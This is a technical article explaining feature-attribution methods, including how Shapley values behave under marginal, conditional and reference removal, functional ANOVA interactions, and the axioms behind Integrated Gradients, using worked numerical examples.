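Some methods avoid substitution by training a separate model on each set of features. Their results indicate how useful the features are for prediction in general, but they are little help in explaining a particular model, because only the one trained on all the features is the model the user wants explained.

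### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Let the model be f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so that it ignores x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The input to explain is (1, 1).

Under both marginal and conditional removal, the expected output is 0 with no features present and 1 with both present. It is also 1 with only x₁ present, because the output depends only on x₁. The two rules differ only when x₂ is present alone. Marginal removal draws x₁ from its own distribution, so v({2}) = 0. Conditional removal draws x₁ from cases where x₂ = 1, where x₁ averages 0.9, so v({2}) = 0.9.

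Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values:

| | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55 |
| Feature 2 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45 |

Under conditional removal, the ignored feature gets almost half the credit. In general, its share is half the correlation, so it is zero only when the correlation is zero.

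Conditional removal also makes the choice of summary matter more. Occlusion, which measures what is lost when each feature is removed alone, gives (0.1, 0), so both features look unimportant because each can stand in for the other. Measuring what each feature adds on its own gives (1, 0.9), and both look decisive. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a simulation with four features, one of them pure noise. With conditional removal and a correlation of 0.9, the noise feature contributed as much on its own as the three real ones, while removing any single feature had little effect.

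### True to the model

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that a feature which never changes the model's output should receive an attribution of zero, a property they call Dummy. Reference and marginal removal always satisfy Dummy, but conditional removal can violate it, even on real data. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features, and conditional removal gave nonzero attributions to the seven it ignored. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it relies on a forbidden feature.

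Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reach the same position through a causal argument. They distinguish a property of a person, such as her income, from the number entered into the model. The entered numbers cause the output, regardless of how the real properties affect each other. To measure the effect of one entered number, an experimenter would set it and let the others vary as usual, keeping any correlations among them, which gives exactly the marginal formula.

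Lundberg and Lee justified marginal removal in SHAP only as an easily computed approximation to their conditional definition. Janzing and colleagues argue instead that marginal removal is the correct choice, and that attempts to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates are mistaken.

Their argument is enough to determine what happens when someone edits the income field on a form, but not what would happen if the applicant found a better-paid job, because her savings and debts would probably change as well. Working that out takes a causal model of her finances, which neither formula contains.

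### True to the data

The case for conditional removal interprets v(S) differently, as the best prediction available to someone who knows only the features in S. In the example above, a person who sees x₂ = 1 should expect the model to output 0.9, and predicting 0 would ignore what she knows. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues argue that conditional removal is the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that it lets users interpret attributions as measures of information. That is a good reason to choose it when the question is about information, but it doesn't apply when an auditor wants to know which fields a program reads.

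*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither option is right in general, and gives one application that suits each.

For marginal removal, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was close to guaranteed, because a feature's marginal attribution in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to the mean. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, the scale they measured. The experiment therefore illustrates this algebra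 more than it tests marginal against conditional removal.

Chen and colleagues applied conditional removal to a search for genes that influence a patient's response to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from any correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes at each point in the list than ranking by marginal attributions.

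Conditional removal helped here because the Lasso had presumably dropped some genes that mattered, and spreading credit among correlated genes gave the dropped ones some credit. When a model has already found the right features, the same spreading gives credit to features the model doesn't use, as it did with f = x₁. Chen and colleagues also report that an Elastic Net, a regression that keeps correlated genes together, spreads the credit within the model. A biologist can therefore switch to an Elastic Net and keep the simpler marginal formula.

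A bank's auditor might find both conditional and marginal removal useful. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on health survey data from 25,535 people but left out body mass index. Conditional removal still credited that feature, because it correlates with waist circumference and other features the model used. If the missing feature were ethnicity, that credit could help the auditor spot a model that relies on stand-ins for it. Marginal removal would give ethnicity zero credit, which correctly reflects that it is not an input to the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

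They judge that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI, where the goal is to explain the model itself. That seems right for the applicant, the auditor and the engineer in the previous section, who ask about a particular program. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy, and compares both options on an income-prediction task.

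### When the options agree

Fumagalli and colleagues prove when the choice makes no difference:

- If the features are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same value function, because knowing one feature reveals nothing about the others.
- If the model is linear, marginal removal gives the same result as reference removal with every feature's mean as the reference.
- If the features are independent and the model is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each feature while the others stay fixed, all three options agree, again with the means as the reference.

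Marginal and conditional removal can give different results even when the model is linear, as they did for f = x₁.

The model from the first section, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, is multilinear. At (2, 1), with independent standard normal features, all three options give Shapley values of (3, 2). If the correlation rises to 0.9, they separate:

| Removal | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
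| Marginal | 2.55 | 1.55 | 4.1 |
| Conditional | 4.35 | −0.25 | 4.1 |

The sums fall to 4.1 because marginal and conditional removal compare the prediction of 5 with the average prediction, which is now 0.9. Feature 2 has a negative attribution under conditional removal because x₂ is lower than expected given x₁. When x₁ = 2, x₂ averages 1.8 and the expected output is 7.4. Learning that x₂ is only 1 lowers the output to 5. The attribution is therefore negative, even though a higher x₂ raises the output at this input and the other two rules give feature 2 a positive attribution.

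Marginal and conditional removal give the same Shapley values when features are independent, and sometimes when they are dependent. Sarpong and Commey write that the values differ whenever features are dependent, which is slightly too strong. For the model x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), both methods give (1, 1) at any correlation, because the credit that correlation shifts from x₁ to x₂ equals the credit it shifts back. At most other inputs, the two methods differ when the features are correlated.

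### Inputs unlike anything in the data

Marginal removal combines values that may never occur together. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, 95% of real cases with x₁ = 1 have x₂ between about 0.05 and 1.75. Marginal removal draws x₂ without regard to x₁, and about 56% of its draws fall outside that range. Reference removal has the same problem whenever the reference differs from the input, because it combines values from two cases.

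This does no harm for f = x₁. But a flexible model has learned little about feature combinations missing from its training data, and its outputs there can be close to arbitrary. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the other two. Keeping x₁ and x₂ while redrawing x₃ almost always breaks x₃ = x₁x₂, so the explanation depends on how the model handles impossible inputs.

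On this dataset, a model that returns x₃ and a model that multiplies x₁ by x₂ make identical predictions on every real case. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0, and the input is (2, 1, 2). Marginal removal gives attributions of (0, 0, 2) for the model that returns x₃ and (1, 1, 0) for the one that multiplies. Conditional removal gives (1/3, 1/3, 4/3) for both, because it evaluates the models only on possible inputs.

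An engineer debugging the code needs the marginal answer, because the two models use different fields. The models are interchangeable for someone who cares only about predictions on real cases, so it is odd for their explanations to have nothing in common.

A developer can also exploit this dependence on unrealistic inputs by making a model behave differently on them to hide how it treats real people.

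### Distributions that are hard to estimate

Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs but requires far more knowledge of the data. An exact calculation needs a separate conditional distribution for each of the 2ᵈ sets of features. When the features follow a joint normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, a formula gives all the conditional means:

E[X_rest | x_S] = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · Σ_S,S⁻¹ · (x_S − μ_S)

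With two standard normal features, this reduces to the correlation times the known value, which is where the 0.9 came from. Chen and colleagues used the formula to compute conditional Shapley values for linear models. Real data are rarely normal, so other researchers have fitted more flexible distributions or trained neural networks to generate the missing values. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that the need to model these expectations is a disadvantage that marginal removal does not share.

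Errors in the estimate carry over into the explanation. If an analyst estimates the correlation in the f = x₁ example as 0.7 instead of 0.9, the credit for the ignored feature falls from 0.45 to 0.35, even though the model is the same.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious shortcut, averaging over the training examples that match the applicant on the features in S, fails with continuous features. If nobody else in the data has exactly her income, debt or account balance, then matching on any one of these leaves only the applicant herself. The first feature in the ordering therefore gets the entire gap between her prediction and the average, and the rest get nothing. Since every feature comes first equally often, all of them receive equal credit, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would be enough to cause this. Accepting near matches helps,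 but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose that threshold.

Even with a perfect estimate, the user still has to decide which features to include. Suppose the dataset in the f = x₁ example gains a third column that duplicates x₂. The conditional Shapley values change from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the only feature the model uses now gets less credit than the two it ignores combined. Marginal removal gives (1, 0, 0). Kumar and colleagues, who derive the general formulas for a duplicated column, point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could disagree because only one included a redundant feature. They call the choice between marginal and conditional removal a "catch-22", and doubt that Shapley values are a suitable measure of feature importance outside narrow settings. Their objection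 is strongest for a user who can't say whether her question is about the program or the data. A user who can say still has to accept the drawbacks of one kind of removal, but she knows which drawbacks she is accepting.

People also choose the simpler options because they take less computation. Reference removal needs only one run of the model to evaluate v(S), whereas marginal removal needs a run for every sampled case. Covert and colleagues reported in 2020 that marginal removal was the default in the SHAP software. Fumagalli and colleagues, whose 2025 framework accommodates all three options, used conditional removal in their simulation, where they knew the true distribution, but marginal removal for real data on Californian house prices.

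Readers cannot tell from the label "SHAP" which option someone used. One version of Tree SHAP, an algorithm for decision trees and forests, approximates conditional removal by following the model's own branches and weighting them by how many training examples took each one. Since the trees contain no information about features they never split on, this version assigns those features zero attribution, even where true conditional removal would not.

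### Choosing the reference input

A feature whose value matches the reference gets no credit, so Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a reference that suits the person who will use the explanation. When a bank explains a refusal, it can choose a reference that shares the applicant's age and differs only in things she could change, such as her education. The bank should state that it chose the reference this way, because a zero for age would otherwise look like evidence that the model ignores age.

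A manager who compares an applicant with a "typical customer" might use the mean of every feature. This is safe for a linear model because it gives the same result as marginal removal. For other models, the mean can be an odd choice. If half of the customers own a home, the mean customer owns half a home, and the model has never seen such a person. Averaging the model's predictions over many real customers avoids this problem, but it takes more computation and makes the comparison harder to picture.

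In images, the reference colour determines which pixels can receive credit. Suppose a linear model gives a pixel the weight w, and pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. The pixel's attribution is w(x − r), where x is its value and r is the reference value. A mid-grey pixel with x = 0.5 therefore gets +0.5w against a black reference and −0.5w against a white one. A black pixel gets zero against black and −w against white. A black reference would therefore give no credit to the black ball from the first section, and a white one would give none to the background. Neither colour represents missing information to the model, which may have learned that black patches indicate night or a shadow.

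Researchers have tried references that depend on the image, such as a blurred copy or patches that a generative model fills in to match the surroundings. Filling in patches is closer to conditional removal, so it depends on how well the generative model predicts the missing content. The explanation method also determines which altered images the model being explained is given. Integrated Gradients with a black reference uses darker versions of the whole photograph, while Shapley values require images that mix original pixels with black ones. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the mixtures less realistic.

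### Deleting or masking words

Text has no natural zero value to represent a missing word. LIME deletes words, which shifts every later word to a new position and often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Occasionally the sentence still reads well but has the opposite meaning, as when "not" is deleted from "not good". The change in the model's output then reflects the reversed meaning more than the loss of a word.

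The alternative is to replace a word with a special masking symbol. This works well only if the model learned during training that the symbol stands for something unknown. Covert and colleagues describe classifiers trained with some inputs blanked out. With the usual classification objective, such a model learns to predict from the remaining inputs, so blanking a feature approximates conditional removal. For a model without that training, the symbol is another unfamiliar input. Even a model trained on occasional masks may never have seen a sentence with nearly every word masked, and computing Shapley values requires many such sentences.

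A text reference can be far from neutral, as it was for a sentiment classifier that Fumagalli and colleagues examined. The classifier's scores run from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. It gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" about 0.81 and the reference about 0.54. A complete attribution therefore divides only about 0.27 among the words and leaves two thirds of the positive score unattributed to any of them. Fumagalli and colleagues interpret the 0.54 as a bias towards positive reviews, but it could also be an arbitrary response to an input unlike any review. Scoring the reference takes one query, and anyone who publishes such an attribution can report that score next to it.

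## Dividing credit among features that act together

Once the bank has decided how to treat an absent feature, it can compute the model's output for any set of present features. It still has to decide how to assign credit for output that appears only when several features are present together. In the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (2, 1), the product contributes 2 units. Occlusion gave each feature credit for all 2 units, while the Shapley value gave each feature 1.

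### Main effects and interactions

Statisticians separate shared output from the rest with functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance). It writes a function as a constant plus a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Functional ANOVA computes a term for each set of features, starting with the smallest sets. The term for a set S is v(S) minus the terms for all the smaller sets inside S, so it contains only what S adds beyond them. Terms for single features are called main effects, and terms for larger sets are called interactions.

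Game theorists get the same numbers in one step from the Möbius transform:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over every set T contained in S, including the empty set and S itself. Fumagalli and colleagues show that m(S) is the functional ANOVA term for S at the explained input. For a pair of features, the formula becomes

m({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

In the example, this is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2, and the main effects are 2 and 1. Summing m over all subsets of S gives v(S), so no information is lost. But 2ᵈ terms are too many to read, and attribution methods differ in how they condense them.

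The split depends on the removal rule. If the reference input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), the main effects become 1.5 and 1 and the interaction shrinks to 0.5, because part of the product now counts as main effects. Conditional removal can produce an interaction in a model that has none. For f = x₁ at (1, 1) with a correlation of 0.9, the values from the previous section give m({1, 2}) = 1 − 1 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, which arises here because the two features carry overlapping information, even though the model uses only one of them.

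### Leaving interactions out, sharing them or counting them whole

In a framework presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025, Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to measure a feature's effect:

- The pure effect is v({i}) − v(∅), what the feature adds on its own. It equals m({i}) and leaves out every interaction.
- The full effect is what the output loses when only feature i is removed. It counts every interaction that involves the feature at its whole value.
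- The partial effect is the Shapley value, which gives each feature an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

The shares are equal because an interaction among the features in T appears only when the last of them arrives. In a random order, each member of T is equally likely to be last, so each receives m(T)/|T| on average.

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate this with the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ and independent features with mean 0, where each term of the formula is one functional ANOVA term. Feature 1 receives these weights:

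| Effect | x₁ | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ | Total for feature 1 at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 11/6 |
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The model's output at (1, 1, 1) is 5. Over all three features, the pure effects add up to 3, the partial effects to 5 and the full effects to 8, so only the partial effects satisfy completeness.

Attributions that satisfy completeness can still hide how the features combine. Suppose one bank approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has both a steady job and a deposit, while a second bank approves anyone who has at least one of them. For an applicant with both, measured against someone with neither, the job and the deposit each get a Shapley value of 1/2 at either bank, so the Shapley values alone cannot distinguish the two rules. The pure and full effects can. Each item has a pure effect of 0 and a full effect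 of 1 at the first bank, because both items are necessary, and a pure effect of 1 and a full effect of 0 at the second, because either item is enough.

The framework also covers groups of features, which is useful for images, where a single pixel means little. In the three-feature model at (1, 1, 1), features 1 and 2 together add 3 units when feature 3 is absent, and removing both lowers the output by 4 units when feature 3 is present. Their interaction alone adds 1 unit, or 2 if the triple term is included.

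### A grid of familiar methods

Many existing methods compute one of these three effects with a particular removal rule. Occlusion computes the full effect with reference removal, and PredDiff computes it with conditional removal. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction at each value of one feature, with the other features drawn from the data. Subtracting the overall average prediction gives the pure effect with marginal removal. The same subtraction on an M plot gives the pure effect with conditional removal.

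Global methods apply the same three effects to a quantity that describes the whole dataset, which for Sobol' indices is the variance of the predictions. The closed index measures the variance due to a feature alone, and the total index adds all the interactions that involve it. If the three features in the example above are independent standard normal variables, each of the five terms has variance 1. The weights in the table then give feature 1 a closed index of 1 and a total index of 3, out of a total variance of 5.

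Permutation importance and SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance) measure how much a feature reduces the model's error. SAGE uses conditional removal in its definition but marginal removal in practice.

| Quantity explained | Removal | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Reference | | Shapley with one reference | Occlusion |
| Prediction | Marginal | Partial dependence | Marginal SHAP | |
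| Prediction | Conditional | M plot | Conditional SHAP | PredDiff |
| Variance of predictions | Marginal, independent features | Closed Sobol' index | Shapley value of the variance | Total Sobol' index |
| Model error | Marginal | | SAGE in practice | Permutation importance |

To find a place in this grid, Fumagalli and colleagues suggest that practitioners answer four questions:

1. Should the explanation cover one prediction or the model's general behaviour?
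2. Should it report single features, groups or interactions?
3. Should it ignore the distribution of the features, include it partly or include it fully? These options correspond to reference, marginal and conditional removal.
4. Should it leave out interactions, share them or count them whole?

The questions narrow the choice but don't match each effect to an end task, though the definitions give some guidance. An engineer who wants to delete one field from the application form needs the full effect because the other fields will stay, while a manager who wants to divide a score gap among the fields needs the partial effect.

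Cost also matters. Pure and full effects need only two evaluations of the value function per feature, while exact Shapley values need all 2ᵈ.

Some methods don't fit the grid. Fumagalli and colleagues say it doesn't fully cover LIME, because LIME weights altered inputs by their distance from the original, and that it leaves out counterfactual explanations. Some gradient methods also split an interaction more finely than functional ANOVA does, into pieces known as Taylor interactions.

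### Interactions in simulated and real data

Fumagalli and colleagues tested the framework on the function 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with a fourth feature that has no effect. They drew 10,000 samples at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, fitted a regression with the correct terms, and explained the prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1).

When the features were uncorrelated, the three removal rules gave the same effects. For feature 1, the formula gives a pure effect of 2, a partial effect of 2.83 and a full effect of 4. Correlation left the reference-based effects unchanged but changed some of the marginal ones. Under marginal removal, the pure effect of feature 3 is 2 plus the correlation, so it rises to 2.9 at a correlation of 0.9. It rises because feature 3 multiplies x₁x₂, and the average of that product grows as features 1 and 2 become more correlated.

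With conditional removal, the irrelevant feature looked about as important on its own as the real ones. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives pure effects of 6.4 for the irrelevant feature and 6.5 for the real ones. The researchers knew the function and the distribution, so the experiment mostly confirms that the software reproduces the theory.

Real data are harder to interpret. In a model of California house prices, median income explained almost none of the variance in predictions on its own, but it had a strong full effect through its interactions with latitude and longitude. The interaction between latitude and longitude was negative. If the features were independent, this interaction would be a variance, which cannot be negative, so the negative value must come from dependence between features or from estimation error.

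In a neural network trained on the same data, latitude and longitude had negative pure importance for accuracy because the model predicted worse with one real coordinate and one random coordinate than with two random ones. Fumagalli and colleagues advise caution with pure effects on error when the removal rule breaks dependencies between features in this way.

The film-review sentence from the previous section, "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", shows why a single number per word can mislead. With every other word masked, "but" lowered the sentiment score. Its Shapley value was nevertheless positive, because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". This fits the grammar, since "but" signals that the criticism is not the final verdict. "Acting" also lowered the score on its own, which Fumagalli and colleagues suggest may indicate a bias in the model.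 It could equally be an odd response to a sentence with almost every word masked.

### The Shapley axioms

The Shapley value is more than a compromise between pure and full effects. It is the only way to divide a value function's output that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. This is completeness.
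- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes v gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always change v by the same amount get equal shares.
- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, the shares are the same weighted sum of the shares for each.

The Möbius transform makes the proof short. Apart from a constant, any value function is a sum of games, one for each set T, in which the output is m(T) if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. By linearity, we can treat each game separately. Features outside T get nothing by the dummy axiom, those inside it get equal shares by symmetry, and these shares add up to m(T) by efficiency. Each member of T therefore gets m(T)/|T|.

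The proof relies heavily on the symmetry axiom, which is nearly the same as assuming that each interaction should be split equally. The proof therefore isn't independent evidence that an equal split is right.

Lundberg and Lee relied on a theorem of this kind in 2017 when they claimed to unify additive explanation methods. They pointed out that six earlier methods, including LIME, all approximate a prediction by a constant plus one number for each feature present. They argued that within this class, only the Shapley value satisfies all three of local accuracy (their name for efficiency), missingness (absent features get zero), and consistency. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution does not fall.

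Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample is a method that always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and credits each with the change it makes. This method has all three properties, but for the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0, it gives all the credit to x₃, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. Requiring symmetry as well fixes the error by ruling out this method.

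A more serious difficulty is that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function v. For f = x₁ in the previous section, (1, 0) and (0.55, 0.45) were both Shapley values, each unique for its own removal rule. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless as a reason to prefer one version of SHAP. That is a little strong, because the theorem does determine how to divide the output once the user has chosen v and accepted the axioms. But the 2017 paper unified the methods mainly in the form of their output. LIME and SHAP both return one number per feature, and those numbers differ unless LIME uses the weights that produce Shapley values.

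### The axioms of Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues derived Integrated Gradients from a different list of axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this test wherever the function is flat. Implementation invariance requires the same attributions for two networks that give the same output on every input, even if they are built differently. The list also includes completeness, dummy and linearity.

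These axioms still permit many methods. For any smooth path γ from the reference input to x, a user can integrate the gradient along the path:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα

Every such path method satisfies all the listed conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues then add symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the function's output, and the two features equal each other in both the input and the reference, they must get equal attributions. They prove that the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, is the only single path that always guarantees this.

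The restriction to a single path matters because a Shapley value with one reference input, which averages over d! paths, satisfies all the same axioms, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. Each of these paths switches the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time. With two features, the paths run along the edges of a rectangle, while Integrated Gradients takes the diagonal.

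### Where Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ

The simplest function for which the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients assign different credit is x₁²x₂. At (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), the output to divide is 1. The output is zero unless both features are present, so the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2). Integrated Gradients uses the derivatives 2x₁x₂ and x₁², which equal 2α² and α² at the point (α, α) on the straight line from the reference to the input. Integrating these from α = 0 to 1 gives (2/3, 1/3). In general, for a product of powers with reference zero, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a share equal to its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents.

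Sundararajan and Najmi relate the two by dividing each feature's change into k equal steps, treating every step as a separate player, and computing Shapley values for all the steps. Feature 1 gets 0.5 with k = 1, 0.58 with k = 2 and 0.65 with k = 10, approaching 2/3 as the steps become smaller. A random order of many small steps raises both features at nearly the same rate, so the path stays close to the diagonal.

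Under the exponent rule, Integrated Gradients attributions depend on how a feature is encoded. Suppose an engineer replaces the input x₁ with u = x₁² and adjusts the model so that its predictions don't change. The function becomes u·x₂, and Integrated Gradients now gives (1/2, 1/2). A bank could likewise change its attributions by recording income on a logarithmic scale. A Shapley value with a single reference is unaffected, because it uses only each feature's reference value and actual value.

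Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree when each feature appears only to the first power in every term, which is why they matched on x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) uses this connection to approximate the Shapley value with Integrated Gradients, avoiding a computation that grows exponentially with the number of features.

Singling out either method for continuous features requires further axioms, which Sundararajan and Najmi identify by adapting results from economics on cost sharing. Both methods satisfy affine scale invariance, which means that changing a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect its attribution. The methods differ on two other axioms, and there is a plausible case for each.

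Demand monotonicity applies to models whose output never falls when a feature rises. It requires that raising the feature never lowers its attribution. Shapley values satisfy this, but Integrated Gradients can violate it. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two amounts, one supported by the applicant's income and one by her collateral. With amounts of 2 and 3 and a reference of zero, the loan is 2 and Integrated Gradients credits all of it to income. If her income rises to support 4, the loan rises to 3 but the credit for income drops to 0, because collateral is now the limit. The Shapley values for income are 1 before the rise and 1.5 after it. (For the smaller of two features at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their definition gives 1/2 each.)

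Proportionality favours Integrated Gradients over Shapley values. It requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ with a salary of 5 and rental income of 1, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, or 36 per unit of income. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, so a unit of rental income gets more credit than a unit of salary, although the model's output depends only on their sum.

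The lender therefore can't choose a method from a uniqueness theorem alone. She might want to know the limiting factor, in which case the drop to 0 is informative, or she might want applicants never to see a feature's credit fall when their finances improve. Sarpong and Commey describe choosing a method as choosing which axioms to retain. That description is accurate but incomplete, because the reason for wanting an axiom has to come from the end task.

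### Changing the path in Integrated Gradients

Many researchers integrate the gradients along a path other than the straight line. On images, the straight line brightens every pixel at the same rate, and the gradients along it can be noisy. Guided Integrated Gradients first moves the features with the smallest gradients, and other variants use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic.

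In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (KDD 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues instead introduce broad structure before fine detail. They use singular value decomposition to write the difference between the image and the reference as a sum of simple patterns, then add the patterns from largest to smallest. A parameter controls how much these additions overlap, and at its maximum of 1 the method becomes ordinary Integrated Gradients. They report cleaner maps and better scores on image classifiers.

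The new path keeps completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. Kim and colleagues also prove that if rotating or reflecting an image never changes the classifier's output, the attributions rotate or reflect with the image. This form of symmetry is weaker than the original axiom, which concerns swapping any two features.

Suppose a model multiplies the two top pixels of a 2 × 2 image, and the reference is black. The image has values 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. Integrated Gradients gives each top pixel 1/2 because they have equal values and equal roles. If the patterns enter one after the other, the spectral path gives the left pixel about 0.28 and the right pixel about 0.72. The first pattern raises the left pixel to 1.17 but the right one only to 0.72, and the second pattern brings both to 1.

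A user might accept this in exchange for less noise. But Kim and colleagues caution that their path is optimal in how well the partial images approximate the final one, which doesn't establish that the attributions are faithful. They add that the straight line doesn't guarantee faithful attributions either.

### Attempts in 2026 to combine the two families

In *GRALIS*, Fanale (2026) tries to merge Shapley values and Integrated Gradients into one estimator. A benchmark motivated this: methods that remove groups of features did well on different measures of faithfulness than methods that follow gradients. GRALIS averages over sets of present features, as the Shapley value does, but for each set it moves the features together along a path and collects gradients.

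The result discounts interactions twice. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), feature 1 can get credit only in the half of the orders where feature 2 comes first. In those orders, it gets half of the product, because the path moves both features together. Each feature therefore gets 1/4, and half of the output is left unassigned. Fanale calculates that when the model is linear in each feature, an interaction among d features receives 1/d of its value in total. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (2, 1), GRALIS without its optional weighting by distance would assign 4 of the 5 units.

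Fanale presents the exact formula for this shortfall as an advantage, since a user can calculate how much is missing. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have no shortfall, so the fusion would need another benefit to justify it. The paper reports a preliminary test on 1,187 images of breast tissue.

GRALIS also proves that every linear and continuous attribution can be written in exactly one way as a weighted integral of contributions. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all fit this template, but with different weights, and the theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. GRALIS is a single-author preprint with no stated peer review, so its theorems and experiment still need independent checking.

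*OperatorSHAP* (2026), a June preprint, connects the two families in a setting where the connection arises more naturally. It explains neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input, such as the temperature at every point of a metal plate, and return another function. Such an input has infinitely many points, and no single point is an obvious player. The paper uses the continuous version of the Shapley value from economics, which gives Integrated Gradients applied to regions of the input function. If the regions are smooth masks that add up to 1 everywhere, their attributions satisfy completeness.

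## Choosing the neighbourhood in which the explanation must hold

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that each extra £1,000 of income would add 2 points to her score. This may be true for an increase of £1,000 but false for one of £50,000, because the score can level off or start to fall in between. An attribution summarises a complicated model in a few numbers, so it can be accurate only over some set of altered inputs, called its neighbourhood. Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods fit a simple model to the complicated one and differ mainly in the neighbourhood where they fit it.

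### One procedure behind eight methods

Han and colleagues call the procedure local function approximation. A user has to specify four things:

- a class G of simple models, usually linear ones
- a distribution Z of random changes ξ
- an operation that applies ξ to the input x and produces an altered input x_ξ, such as addition or multiplication
- a loss ℓ, which measures how far a simple model g is from f at x_ξ

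The explanation is the model g in G that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

The expected loss must be zero exactly when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. The eight methods use two losses:

- squared error: [f(x_ξ) − g(x_ξ)]²
- gradient matching: ‖∇f(x_ξ) − ∇g(x_ξ)‖², with derivatives taken with respect to ξ

Gradient matching compares only slopes, so it determines g up to a constant, which has no effect on the attribution.

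*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) introduced C-LIME, the only one of the eight methods not yet described here. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds normal noise to the features instead of switching them off, gives all samples equal weight, and puts no penalty on large coefficients.

The last column of the table shows what each method returns for the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (2, 1), with zero as the reference.

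| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | x plus normal noise | Gradient matching | (2, 3) |
| Gradient | x plus normal noise, with σ shrinking to 0 | Gradient matching | (2, 3) |
| C-LIME | x plus normal noise | Squared error | (2, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients | x times a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | (3, 2) |
| Gradient times input | x times a factor between a and 1, with a rising to 1 | Gradient matching | (4, 3) |
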